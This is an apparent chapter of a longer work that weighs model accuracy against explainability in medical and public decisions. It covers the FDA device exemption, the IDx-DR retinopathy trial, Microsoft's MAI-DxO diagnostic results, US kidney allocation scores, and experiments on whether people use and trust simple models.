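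The FDA doesn't check an exempt product before it goes on sale, so the doctor's review has to take the place of the regulator's. Under the law, the maker only has to intend for the doctor to be able to review the advice, and the guidance suggests only that some makers may need to test this with users. Suppose a program gives bad advice about 50 patients in 1,000, and a doctor who reads the supporting information catches half of the bad advice. She would miss 25 bad recommendations if she read it for every patient, and 45 if she read it for one in five.

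The exemption also gives the patient no right to see this information. A woman who doubts her follow-up plan has to ask her doctor, who can look up what the program used and check whether it has the wrong family history. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, which still counts as a medical device.

### An eye test that needs no eye doctor

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, tests for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It could never have qualified for the exemption, because it analyses photographs and no doctor reviews its conclusion before the patient gets it. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty to receive FDA authorisation, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

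About a third of people with diabetes have diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Regular screening prevents most of this blindness, but there are too few eye doctors, and many patients never see one. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease and so needs to see a specialist. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the clinic gets the result during the visit, without a specialist interpreting the images.

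The software first checks that the photographs are good enough. Separate neural networks then look for particular kinds of damage, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings into a single result.

The designers, led by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, could have trained one network to diagnose directly from the photograph. They argued that such a network might rely on features unrelated to the disease, such as the colour of the retina, which varies between ethnic groups. The chest X-ray network that learned from the word "portable" made this kind of mistake. The designers also pointed to experiments in which changes too small for a person to notice made whole-image networks miss obvious disease. A detector for bleeding looks for a sign doctors recognise, so an eye doctor can check its findings against the photograph.

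This makes IDx-DR easier to check than a whole-image network, but not interpretable, because each detector is itself a neural network. The detectors are also limited to the kinds of damage that the designers chose, and a retinal photograph contains more information than that. For example, other researchers' networks can identify the patient's sex from one, which eye doctors can't do. A whole-image network might find an early sign of disease that nobody has named yet.

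### The trial and what it proved

The main argument for letting IDx-DR work alone is the trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. They compared the software's answers with those of a specialist centre in Wisconsin. The centre had much better images than the software did, with wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's layers.

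The researchers set targets in advance. The software had to flag more than 85% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of the people without it (its specificity). Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, and it could give a result for 96.1% of patients. With the margin of error included, the range for sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the target.

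In the trial, 23.8% of people had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would catch about 208 of the 238 cases, miss about 30, and refer about 71 of the other 762 patients unnecessarily. At a clinic where only 10% of patients had the disease, it would send 87 of every 1,000 patients to a specialist correctly and 84 by mistake, so almost half of its referrals would be wrong.

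A wrongly referred patient doesn't need an explanation of the model to get the mistake corrected, because the eye doctor examines her and finds nothing seriously wrong. The 30 people whose disease the software misses are worse off, because they have no reason to challenge a result that says they are well, and may have to wait until their next yearly screening for it to be found. A more detailed report might help if someone compared it with the photographs, but the test is meant to be used without that check.

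Unlike the pneumonia network, IDx-DR was tested in a trial on new patients, so it has much more of the evidence that people ask for when they argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. But the trial measured only whether the software agreed with the specialist centre, not whether it saved anyone's sight. The result also applies only to similar patients, one disease and the equipment used in the trial. An eye doctor might notice signs of a different eye disease in a patient's photographs, but the patient can't count on the software to detect them.

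*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested a rival maker's autonomous eye software on new patients, more than 1,200 in total.

### Who answers for a missed diagnosis?

The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the software's diagnoses, so the clinicians who use it don't have to. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The arrangement is reasonable because the clinic's doctor doesn't interpret the photographs and may not be qualified to. It also gives the maker a reason to keep the software from being used on patients for whom there is no evidence that it works.

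But liability does not guarantee compensation for a patient who loses her sight after the software clears her. The maker has said publicly that the software will miss about 13 in every 100 people with the disease, so it could argue that a miss doesn't prove the product was faulty. The trial that justifies using the software might therefore make an individual patient's claim harder to win.

In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that accountability usually falls on whoever makes the decision, but becomes unclear when no clinician reviews the software's output. Their example is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays in places without a radiologist. They argue that patients there don't learn that software has read their X-ray or how often the software is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human check. They base this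 on published documents rather than interviews with patients, so some clinics may do better than they suggest.

A right to a human check would help a patient more than an explanation of the neural network would. But the clinic uses the software because there are no radiologists, so that right is hard to provide. If the alternative is no screening, insisting on a reviewable system could leave more people with untreated tuberculosis.

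### Approving updates in advance

A trial tests one version of a product. IDx-DR was a locked model, meaning it did not keep learning after release, so the version clinics bought would behave like the one in the trial. A self-learning version, which device regulators call adaptive, could adjust to each clinic's camera and patients, but each change would make the trial result a less reliable guide to its performance.

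Locking creates a different problem, because the maker may need the FDA's permission to release an improvement. In 2022 Congress offered a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. When the maker applies to sell the device, it also describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

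In an invented example, the maker of an eye test plans to retrain its detectors every year. Under the plan, the maker must test each new version on 1,000 new patients, have specialists grade their eyes, and release the update only if sensitivity is at least 85% and specificity at least 82.5%. One year the new version passes with 88% and 84%. But if the old version's specificity was 90.7%, it would have referred 71 of the 762 healthy patients unnecessarily, while the new version refers about 122. A good plan should also limit how much worse an update may be than the version it replaces.

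An updated version may miss different people than the previous version did, even if their scores are identical, so a patient who wants to dispute her result needs to know which version produced it.

Such a plan would only partly satisfy the European judges who objected to systems that change their own rules. The FDA approves the test that a future version must pass, but doesn't see the version itself. If the maker's staff run the test and decide whether to release the update, a person still controls each change. But a plan can also cover automatic updates, and then a change might affect a patient before anyone has looked at it.

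Some changes are large enough to need a new study anyway. The maker of IDx-DR developed another version for a cheaper, handheld camera. This camera takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, and its photographs have less contrast and show less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the company tested this version on new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023. The researchers registered the study publicly, and the FDA advised on what to measure.

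### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

IDx-DR checks for one disease, while Microsoft's MAI-DxO is designed to diagnose almost anything. The MAI-DxO results that Microsoft published in October 2026 are the strongest case against choosing a weaker system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

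*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, which had a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranked the possible diseases, another chose tests, a third argued against the leading theory, and the other two watched costs and checked for mistakes. The panel began with two or three sentences about the patient. It could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

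In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked whether he had swallowed any, and he admitted it. A blood test then confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795. Without the panel, the same language model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong.

### How much better must the doctors' second opinions be?

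On these scores, doing without the AI means many more mistakes. In 100 of the hard cases, MAI-DxO makes 17 mistakes and physicians with references make 64. Even if nobody caught any of MAI-DxO's mistakes, second opinions would have to correct 47 of the physicians' 64, or 73%, for the physicians to do as well. On the emergency cases, they would have to correct 33 out of 53, or 62%. A hospital can't justify such a gap by saying that its doctors can explain their decisions, unless it has evidence that those explanations lead to a very high rate of correction.

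However, these figures compare AI with no AI, so they don't measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using a weaker AI system. The 2025 tests give some idea of this loss. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of the hard cases and its less capable GPT-4o in 49.3%, though both models are now old. A hospital that chose GPT-4o because it could test and keep a fixed copy would have made about 29 more mistakes per 100 such cases, and would still have had a black box. Nori and colleagues did not test a model that a doctor could follow line by line. Someone would first have to turn each patient's story into a table for such a model.

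A doctor may not need to understand the model's reasoning, though, if she can check its answer. In the hand sanitiser case, the patient's admission and the blood test supported the diagnosis, and it didn't matter how the model had produced the question. The hospital could let the powerful system suggest diagnoses and require a doctor to confirm them with tests before treatment. This works less well for a prediction. No test can confirm that a patient with pneumonia has a 14% risk of dying, so the doctor has to judge the model that produced the number. Testing for the system's top diagnosis also may not reveal a disease missing from its suggestions.

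### What simulated patients leave out

In the version of the tests that Nori and colleagues describe, MAI-DxO questioned another language model instead of examining a patient. This model had the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and revealed facts only when MAI-DxO requested them. If MAI-DxO ordered a test that the real doctors had not done, the model made up a plausible result. A third model graded the diagnosis. Physicians checked 508 of the replies for hints, objected to eight, and agreed that none gave away the answer. But a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or lie about drinking hand sanitiser.

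Nobody in the 304 hard cases was healthy or had only a harmless complaint, so the cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have it. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and the system recognises it but also wrongly suspects it in 2% of the others. It would raise about 20 false alarms for every real case, and some of the patients wrongly suspected of having the disease would have unnecessary scans or biopsies. The 83% score would be the same whether the false alarm rate was 2% or 20%.

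The physicians were also at a disadvantage. They were generalists working on cases that a journal had picked for being difficult, and in a hospital they would send many of these patients to a specialist. Even when they could use references, they had no colleagues to ask.

The advantage was smaller in a test that used real records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of the hospital's past emergency patients. At the first stage, when staff decide who needs care most urgently, the model named the right disease or something very close in about 51 of 76 cases, and doctors did so in about 42. Second opinions would have to correct only nine of the doctors' 34 mistakes, or 26%, for them to match the model.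 The sample was small and the model was much older than today's best, so the real gap could now be wider. The model also worked only from text, while a doctor in the room could see the patient and the scans.

According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft will next work with Beth Israel to test how well MAI-DxO sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Many people in a waiting room have nothing seriously wrong with them, so the study should be able to measure false alarms. Microsoft has not given a start date.

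If Microsoft wanted to sell the system for this job, it would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption for software that a doctor can review, because the patients would be the users and the decisions would be urgent. It would probably need to prove to the FDA that the system works for hundreds of diseases, whereas the maker of IDx-DR had to do so for only one. A trial of 900 people would include few or no patients with most of those diseases, so Microsoft would need a far larger trial or a much narrower claim.

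## Ranking patients for donated kidneys

Nearly all the citizens' jurors in Manchester and Coventry chose accuracy over explanation for matching donated kidneys to patients. American patients, doctors and officials argued over a similar choice for ten years and settled on a score that uses four facts about the patient. The Americans disagreed about what makes a good match, a question on which the jurors could assume agreement.

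The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the American rules on who gets organs from dead donors. In July 2012 its kidney waiting list had 92,696 people, and only about 11,000 a year received a kidney from a dead donor, according to the OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012). The others depend on dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2021), in *Choice and outcomes in deceased donor kidney assignment*, cite estimates that a transplant adds five to ten years of life.

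The old rules mainly favoured whoever had waited longest. David Robinson told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that a young donor's kidney might go to an old person with few years to live, while a young patient got an old donor's kidney and soon needed another. His book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the rules were replaced.

### Counting the years gained

In 2004 the OPTN's board asked for a study of ranking patients by how much longer each would live with a transplant. Wolfe, McCullough and colleagues (2008), in *Calculating Life Years from Transplant (LYFT)*, set out the method. For a given patient and kidney,

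LYFT = expected years with this transplant − expected years on dialysis without it

Each year on dialysis counts as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life. The OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) gives the example of a 55-year-old with diabetes. Half of such patients would live at least 7.6 years with a transplant and at least 4.0 years without one, a gain of 3.6 years before the adjustment for quality of life. The survival estimates used 17 facts, including the patient's body mass index, the donor's cause of death and how well the patient's and donor's tissue types matched.

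In 2007 the OPTN's kidney committee asked for views on a system that ranked patients mainly by LYFT. In simulations, the system gained more life years than any other the committee had tried, but older people got far fewer kidneys. Patients wanted to be able to move up the list by waiting. Some people warned that patients with low scores might lose hope and even stop dialysis.

The committee's 2008 version therefore combined LYFT with time on dialysis:

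priority = 0.8 × (1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis

D rates the donor's kidney from 0 to 1, with 0 for kidneys likely to last longest. The predicted gain counts most for the best kidneys, and only waiting time counts for the worst. Patients whose immune systems would reject many donors' kidneys got up to four extra points.

### Why the committee dropped LYFT

Critics found this version too complicated and unpredictable. Patients need up-to-date medical tests before a transplant, and many hospitals keep these current only for people near the top of the list. Under the 2008 formula, a patient could be near the top for one kidney and far down for the next.

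After a public forum in January 2009, the committee looked for something simpler. By 2011 it was proposing to give the best fifth of kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival, and most others to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. MDedge's *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal* preferred this proposal to LYFT but objected that it still moved transplants from older patients to younger ones. In *Risk, Prognosis, and Unintended Consequences in Kidney Allocation*, Hippen, Thistlethwaite and Ross (2011) warned that the proposed changes relied on unvalidated models and might discourage living donors. The committee dropped age matching after hearing that it might break age discrimination law.

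It kept the survival score. The OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) says that the committee asked for only four facts "for the sake of simplicity and transparency". They are age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. For someone over 25 without diabetes,

score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if they have had a transplant + 0.130 if they have not started dialysis

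Diabetes adds 1.262 to the score and reduces most of the other weights. A lower score means the patient is expected to live longer. The 20% of adults with the lowest scores get priority for the best 20% of kidneys. The score doesn't count for any other kidneys. For those, patients get a point for each year they have waited, plus points for factors such as a close tissue match.

### Two patients under both systems

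Two invented patients, Ruth and Daniel, differ only in the facts given here. Ruth is 55, has diabetes, has spent eight years on dialysis and would gain 3.6 years, as in the OPTN's example. Daniel is 35, has no diabetes, started dialysis a year ago and would gain nine years. On the simple score, Ruth gets 2.70 and Daniel 0.69. The OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025) converts Daniel's score to 5%, which is well inside the top fifth, while Ruth's is far outside it.

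| Donor kidney | Ruth's priority, 2008 formula | Daniel's priority, 2008 formula | First under the 2008 formula | First under the four-fact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (D = 0.10) | 4.8 | 6.8 | Daniel | Daniel |
| Good (D = 0.25) | 5.4 | 5.8 | Daniel | Ruth |
| Average (D = 0.50) | 6.2 | 4.2 | Ruth | Ruth |

(The table ignores small differences between the two versions of the donor index, and keeps each patient's LYFT the same for every kidney.)

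Under the 2008 formula, Ruth and Daniel swap ranks when D is about 0.29, but another pair might swap at 0.10 or 0.60. Under the later rules, the survival score stops mattering at 0.20 for everyone, so a hospital can tell much more easily which patients' tests to keep current. The later rules are more predictable because they sort patients into two groups, and they would have been almost as predictable if the survival score had used 17 facts.

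Because the score uses only four facts, a patient can more easily find a mistake. One of the OPTN's examples is a 52-year-old without diabetes who has not started dialysis. Her score is 1.44, or 18%, so she has priority for the best kidneys. If her hospital had wrongly recorded diabetes, her score would be 1.94 and she would lose that priority. She could find the error with the OPTN's public calculator, and her score would update automatically once the hospital corrected the record.

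It would be harder for her to argue that the score leaves something out. Heart disease affects survival, for instance, but the committee didn't include it because the OPTN's database had no objective measure of it. *Fixing a Mismatch*, published in November 2025, shows how crude the score can be. A 27-year-old with diabetes, two failed transplants and eight years on dialysis gets 36%, the same as a 64-year-old who has never had a transplant or dialysis. Both are outside the top fifth, so the score doesn't decide between them, and waiting time may well put the younger patient first, but he gets no priority for a kidney that might last him for decades.

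### Limits set by fairness

Even for the best kidneys, several groups come before most of the top fifth, including children, people who have donated an organ, and patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney. In 2010, patients who were incompatible with practically every donor received 0.09 suitable offers a year, or about one every 11 years, while those with no such problem received 17 a year.

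The new rules also count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a hospital put the patient on the list years later. The committee expected this to help ethnic minorities in particular. Under these rules, a long time on dialysis counts against a patient for the best kidneys but in her favour for the rest.

The rules still favour the young. A score that combined age with three medical facts gave the top fifth of patients priority for the best kidneys. *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, 2013), a set of slides for the OPTN's board, reported that 97% of patients aged 18 to 25 were in the top fifth, but only 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody older. Age matching had looked like unlawful discrimination, yet this score still left everyone over 55 without priority. Older patients could get one of the best kidneys if nobody ahead of them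 took it, and they competed for the other four-fifths of kidneys on waiting time. Some public commenters complained about the score's accuracy and its use of age, but the committee didn't change it.

### How many life years did the choice cost?

Friedewald's slides compare the options by how many life years they would add each year in simulations.

| Option | Life years gained | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
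|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Four-fact score for the best fifth of kidneys (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

By these figures, choosing the adopted rules over LYFT gave up about 17,400 life years annually, or roughly a year and a half per transplant. That is a serious objection, but the totals count every year a recipient lives after the operation, including years she would have lived on dialysis. The OPTN's 2012 proposal also estimates the net gain per transplant, which rises from 5.01 to 5.27 years. Multiplied by the number of transplants, that is about 2,100 extra years annually, a quarter of the 8,380. If the same proportion held for LYFT, rejecting it would have lost about 4,400 net years annually. The true figure could well be higher, because LYFT was designed to pick the patients with the most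 to gain.

Most of the lost years come from the committee's decision to use the score for only a fifth of kidneys, which it made to protect other patients' chances. Very few come from using four facts instead of 17. The four-fact score correctly picks which of two recipients will live longer about 69% of the time, and according to the OPTN, a model with every available fact does so about 72% of the time. *Using machine learning and an ensemble of methods to predict kidney transplant* reports 68% for the survival model behind LYFT. These figures come from different groups of patients, so the one-point difference means little, but they don't suggest that LYFT predicted survival better.

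Better predictions may be possible now. The machine-learning model in the same paper beat the four-fact score, and *A Prediction Model for Risk of Death in Kidney Transplant Recipients*, published in April 2026, reports good results at eight centres in Europe and the United States. A complex system need not be less fair. In 2012 Alabama Public Radio reported on a model with thousands of variables that its developers considered just as fair as the rules of the time. They estimated that using it to allocate one year's kidneys would add 5,000 years of life expectancy. That estimate also came from a simulation, and patients don't always accept the kidney they are offered. Many decline and wait for a better one, according to NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved*.

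The UK's system for allocating livers shows a risk of ranking patients by predicted benefit. It gives priority to the patients whose lives a transplant is predicted to extend most. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a 2024 study confirmed that the system was severely biased against younger people, whereas LYFT would have favoured them. The American committee had noticed that the result depends on how many years the formula covers, since a short period favours people who would soon die without a transplant and a long one favours people who could live for decades with it.

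### Did simplicity or public debate matter more?

Public debate influenced who gets donated kidneys more than simplicity did. Patients' objections led the committee to give weight to waiting time in 2008, when the formula still used 17 facts. Amsterdam's welfare clients could not persuade the city to abandon its model's purpose. The kidney committee also reviewed more than 50 simulations that predicted how many transplants each age group, ethnic group and blood type would receive, a method that works just as well for a formula nobody can follow.

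Simplicity probably made agreement easier, because complexity was one of the main complaints about LYFT. But the adopted rules also treated older patients much better, and nobody tested a complicated score with the same limits on its use. So we can't tell how much of the support came from using only four facts.

### Revisions since 2014

The new rules took effect on 4 December 2014, according to Data & Society. In *Transplant trends*, Gentry credits them with reducing the disadvantage of hard-to-match patients and with sending the best fifth of kidneys to the healthiest fifth of recipients. These results concern who received kidneys and don't show that patients gained the predicted 8,380 life years.

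The donor index was more complex than the patient score and used ten facts about the donor, including race. The OPTN published the index's weights in 2012, and they added 0.179 for Black donors. Since e^0.179 is about 1.20, the index treated a Black donor's kidney as about 20% more likely to fail at any given time than one from an otherwise identical donor who wasn't Black. Anyone could see this number, just as doctors could see the asthma term in the pneumonia model, but the OPTN didn't remove race from the index until 2024.

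Race had also affected waiting time. A common formula for estimating kidney function made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so these patients could reach the threshold for joining the list later than they should have. After two national kidney organisations pressed laboratories to stop using the formula, the OPTN required race-neutral results. It then told hospitals to find Black patients already on the list who had lost waiting time and to restore it. The error was easy to identify because the formula was simple. The OPTN could correct it for everyone affected with a single decision because it had power over every hospital's list, whereas Robodebt's victims had to win one case at a time.

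The OPTN has also changed how distance affects a patient's ranking. It now gives priority to patients listed at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor's, as the committee proposed in OPTN (2019).

The OPTN's *Efficiency and Utilization in Kidney and Pancreas Continuous Distribution* (2023) describes a larger change, still unfinished, that would replace the separate groups with one composite score, so that a patient at 21% would no longer rank far below one at 20%. The committee was still reporting on its development in January 2025 (OPTN (2025)), and the network's April 2025 guide to the four-fact score still describes the two groups. A composite score would resemble the 2008 formula, in which every fact trades off against the others. A patient could still check her total if the OPTN published the weights, but she would find it harder to predict her place in the queue for the next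 kidney.

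## Experiments on whether people can use and will accept simpler models

An American kidney patient can check her survival score with a public calculator because the score uses only four facts. Deployers who choose a simple model so that people can check its results assume that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. They may also assume that people prefer simple models, or at least think their decisions are fairer. Researchers have tested these assumptions, mostly in short online experiments, and the results provide only limited support for simple models.

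### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, usually with a model's help. In the first, some of the 1,250 participants had a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's formula, and the other half saw only its price estimates. The two models gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in what they saw.

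After ten practice apartments, each person guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing its output. If the results follow a bell curve, the published test statistics imply that a random member of this group would beat a random member of the other groups about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

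But people with the two-fact formula did not make better use of the model. They departed from its answers about as much as people with the eight-fact black box did. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. This weakens one argument for interpretable models in medicine, that doctors will follow a good model more often if they understand it, although doctors may not behave like people pricing apartments online.

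The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen so that the formula would overprice it. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above an identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The table converts the results for this apartment into the same kind of percentage as before.

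| Experiment | People | What was different | Chance that a black-box user corrected the price more than someone who saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | 55% |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | 60% |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | 50% |
| 4, first half | 397 | No guessing of the model's output | 60% |
| 4, second half | 403 | Also a warning that the apartment was unusual | 50% |

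Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to look at, which made them overlook the odd apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because the warning removed the difference between the groups. People who had correctly guessed the model's high price may also have stayed close to their guess, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess.

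Both remedies take little effort. Allegheny County could ask its call screeners to record their own view of a report before they see the risk score, and software could flag unusual cases, as the FDA already recommends for missing or unusual medical data.

The researchers designed the trap by reading their own formula and seeing from the large weight on bathrooms where it would fail. Doctors likewise spotted the asthma term in the pneumonia model by reading it. A readable model can therefore help someone who has time to study it, even if it distracts someone using it to work through a series of cases.

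### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

People could at least predict the two-fact formula's output easily. In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues found no such advantage for interpretable models in two tasks modelled on public policy (*It's Just Not That Simple*). In one, 168 people who worked in schools saw models that predicted which students would fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in property saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

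Each person used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest. Some of the black boxes came with a post-hoc explanation based on Shapley values. Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house, then name the input that most affected its output overall.

Neither task showed a significant difference between the two kinds of model. On the second task, the school staff picked the right fact 86% of the time with an interpretable model and 92% with a black box. Among the interpretable models, they were right 94% of the time with the linear formula but 78% with the decision tree, because people tended to choose a fact from the top or bottom of the diagram, even though the instructions told them which facts mattered most. Participants in both fields rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

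The design of the comparison favored the black boxes. Everyone received a ranking of the facts by importance, so the second task partly tested whether people could read that ranking. Participants also made only one prediction with each model, whereas the people pricing apartments had ten practice rounds. That may be why only the apartment experiments found an advantage for a simple formula.

Predicting a refusal is also much easier than proving it wrong. Someone who knows that debts count most in a bank's model can guess that lower debts would help. But to get her mortgage refusal reversed, Aisha has to show that the correct debt figure takes her score past the pass mark. She can do that with a scorecard but not with a list of facts ranked by importance.

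Bell and colleagues suggest that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. The best black box was at most about one percentage point more accurate overall than the best interpretable model. It was clearly better at choosing the quarter of houses that tax assessors should inspect, where 85% of its choices were right, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. But the participants saw a different black box, a random forest that was right 78% of the time, the same as the decision tree.

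### Accuracy or an explanation?

People say they want to understand AI decisions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated how important it was that people could understand an AI system's decisions, averaging 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher for uses that rationed something scarce than for those that didn't.

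High-stakes uses differ from low-stakes ones in many other ways, so the researchers also varied the stakes and scarcity within the same five uses, such as allocating vaccines and choosing whom to hire. The 84 people in this study still cared more about explanations when the stakes were high (by 0.33 standard deviations) and when the resource was scarce (by 0.19). Another 261 people rated systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they wanted explanations only slightly less from the more accurate ones.

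People chose differently when they had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. The researchers gave 1,344 Americans a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable system at one end, and a completely explainable but "not at all accurate" one at the other. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, on the accuracy side, so opinions varied widely. High stakes and scarcity, which had made people want explanations more, now pushed them further towards accuracy, but only by a tiny 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations. The shifts were about 0.12 and 0.09 in a smaller study where the same people saw every version, which made the differences more obvious.

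Most deployers face a different choice from the one the slider offered. A system that is never right is of little use, however explainable it is. Allegheny County gave up very little accuracy when it chose the weighted sum, and these participants might have been happy to do the same. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have biased the answers by defining accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes.

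None of the five uses on the slider involved criminal justice, where the British citizens' jurors cared most about explanations. Of the 36 jurors, 17 thought an explanation very important in that scenario, but only one did for kidney transplants. Parole was also among the uses for which Nussberger's participants most wanted explanations. It is unknown whether they would have put accuracy first for parole too.

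A single panel's choice is also a limited guide for a deployer. Van der Veer and colleagues gave both juries the same evidence about screening job applicants. The 18 jurors in Manchester split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

### Does an appeal make a refusal feel fairer?

A deployer may hope that people will accept a refusal more readily if they can understand it or appeal. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a doctoral thesis from TU Delft in the Netherlands, includes an experiment on this in which 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional person whose bank had refused them a loan.

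The story came in 24 versions, which differed in four ways. In some versions, the bank told Kim how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result. In some, an employee checked the cases the software was unsure about. Kim either had no appeal, could send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to make a new decision. The loan was for a house or a holiday.

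Explanations led people to rate the bank as having informed Kim more fairly, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings after allowing for the other differences between the stories. The chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, accounting for about 14% of the variation in its ratings. Neither the kind of appeal nor having an employee check the uncertain cases made a clear difference. People's ratings of the procedure were a much better predictor of how fair they found the whole process than their ratings of the information were.

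Yet an appeal did not make people feel that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice was −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one. The thesis also cites an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

Participants never learned whether Kim's appeal succeeded, so a bank that rejected every appeal would have received the same ratings as one that corrected all its mistakes. The experiment therefore measured how fair a decision feels, not whether it is legitimate, which depends on whether people have good reason to accept it.

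*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later Delft study, came closer to testing simplicity. The researchers interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers about software that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal rentals. All but one judged the integrity of the process by how the system reached its decisions, and they wanted to know what an owner had done wrong. The researchers then showed 223 people either a system that applied rules or one that calculated a probability. The researchers expected the rule-based system to be rated higher for integrity, but found no overall difference.

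This was a mild test because neither system was a black box. The second one came with a list of facts and plus signs that showed how much each fact counted. Yurrita and colleagues had also planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

People rated the system as more competent and more benevolent when a civil servant made the final decision than when it was fully automatic. In the loan experiment, a human check made no difference, perhaps because the employee saw only the cases the software was unsure about. Huang and Grote's warning still applies, since a human decision-maker can make people feel better about a process while making the decision harder to challenge.

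### What a ten-minute task leaves out

The school staff in Bell's study spent about nine minutes on their questions, and the people pricing apartments earned between $1 and $2.50. Nobody stood to lose a job, a benefit or their freedom. The tasks reasonably resemble office work in which an employee handles one file after another, so the finding that a visible formula can distract people may apply to a welfare caseworker.

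The finding from the apartment-pricing experiments is harder to apply to someone challenging a decision about herself. Aisha has weeks to study her refusal, cares about the outcome, and knows the true size of her debts. The people pricing apartments had no private knowledge of them, and every fact they saw was correct. The experiments therefore did not test wrong facts in the file, the kind of mistake that a simple model makes easiest to challenge.

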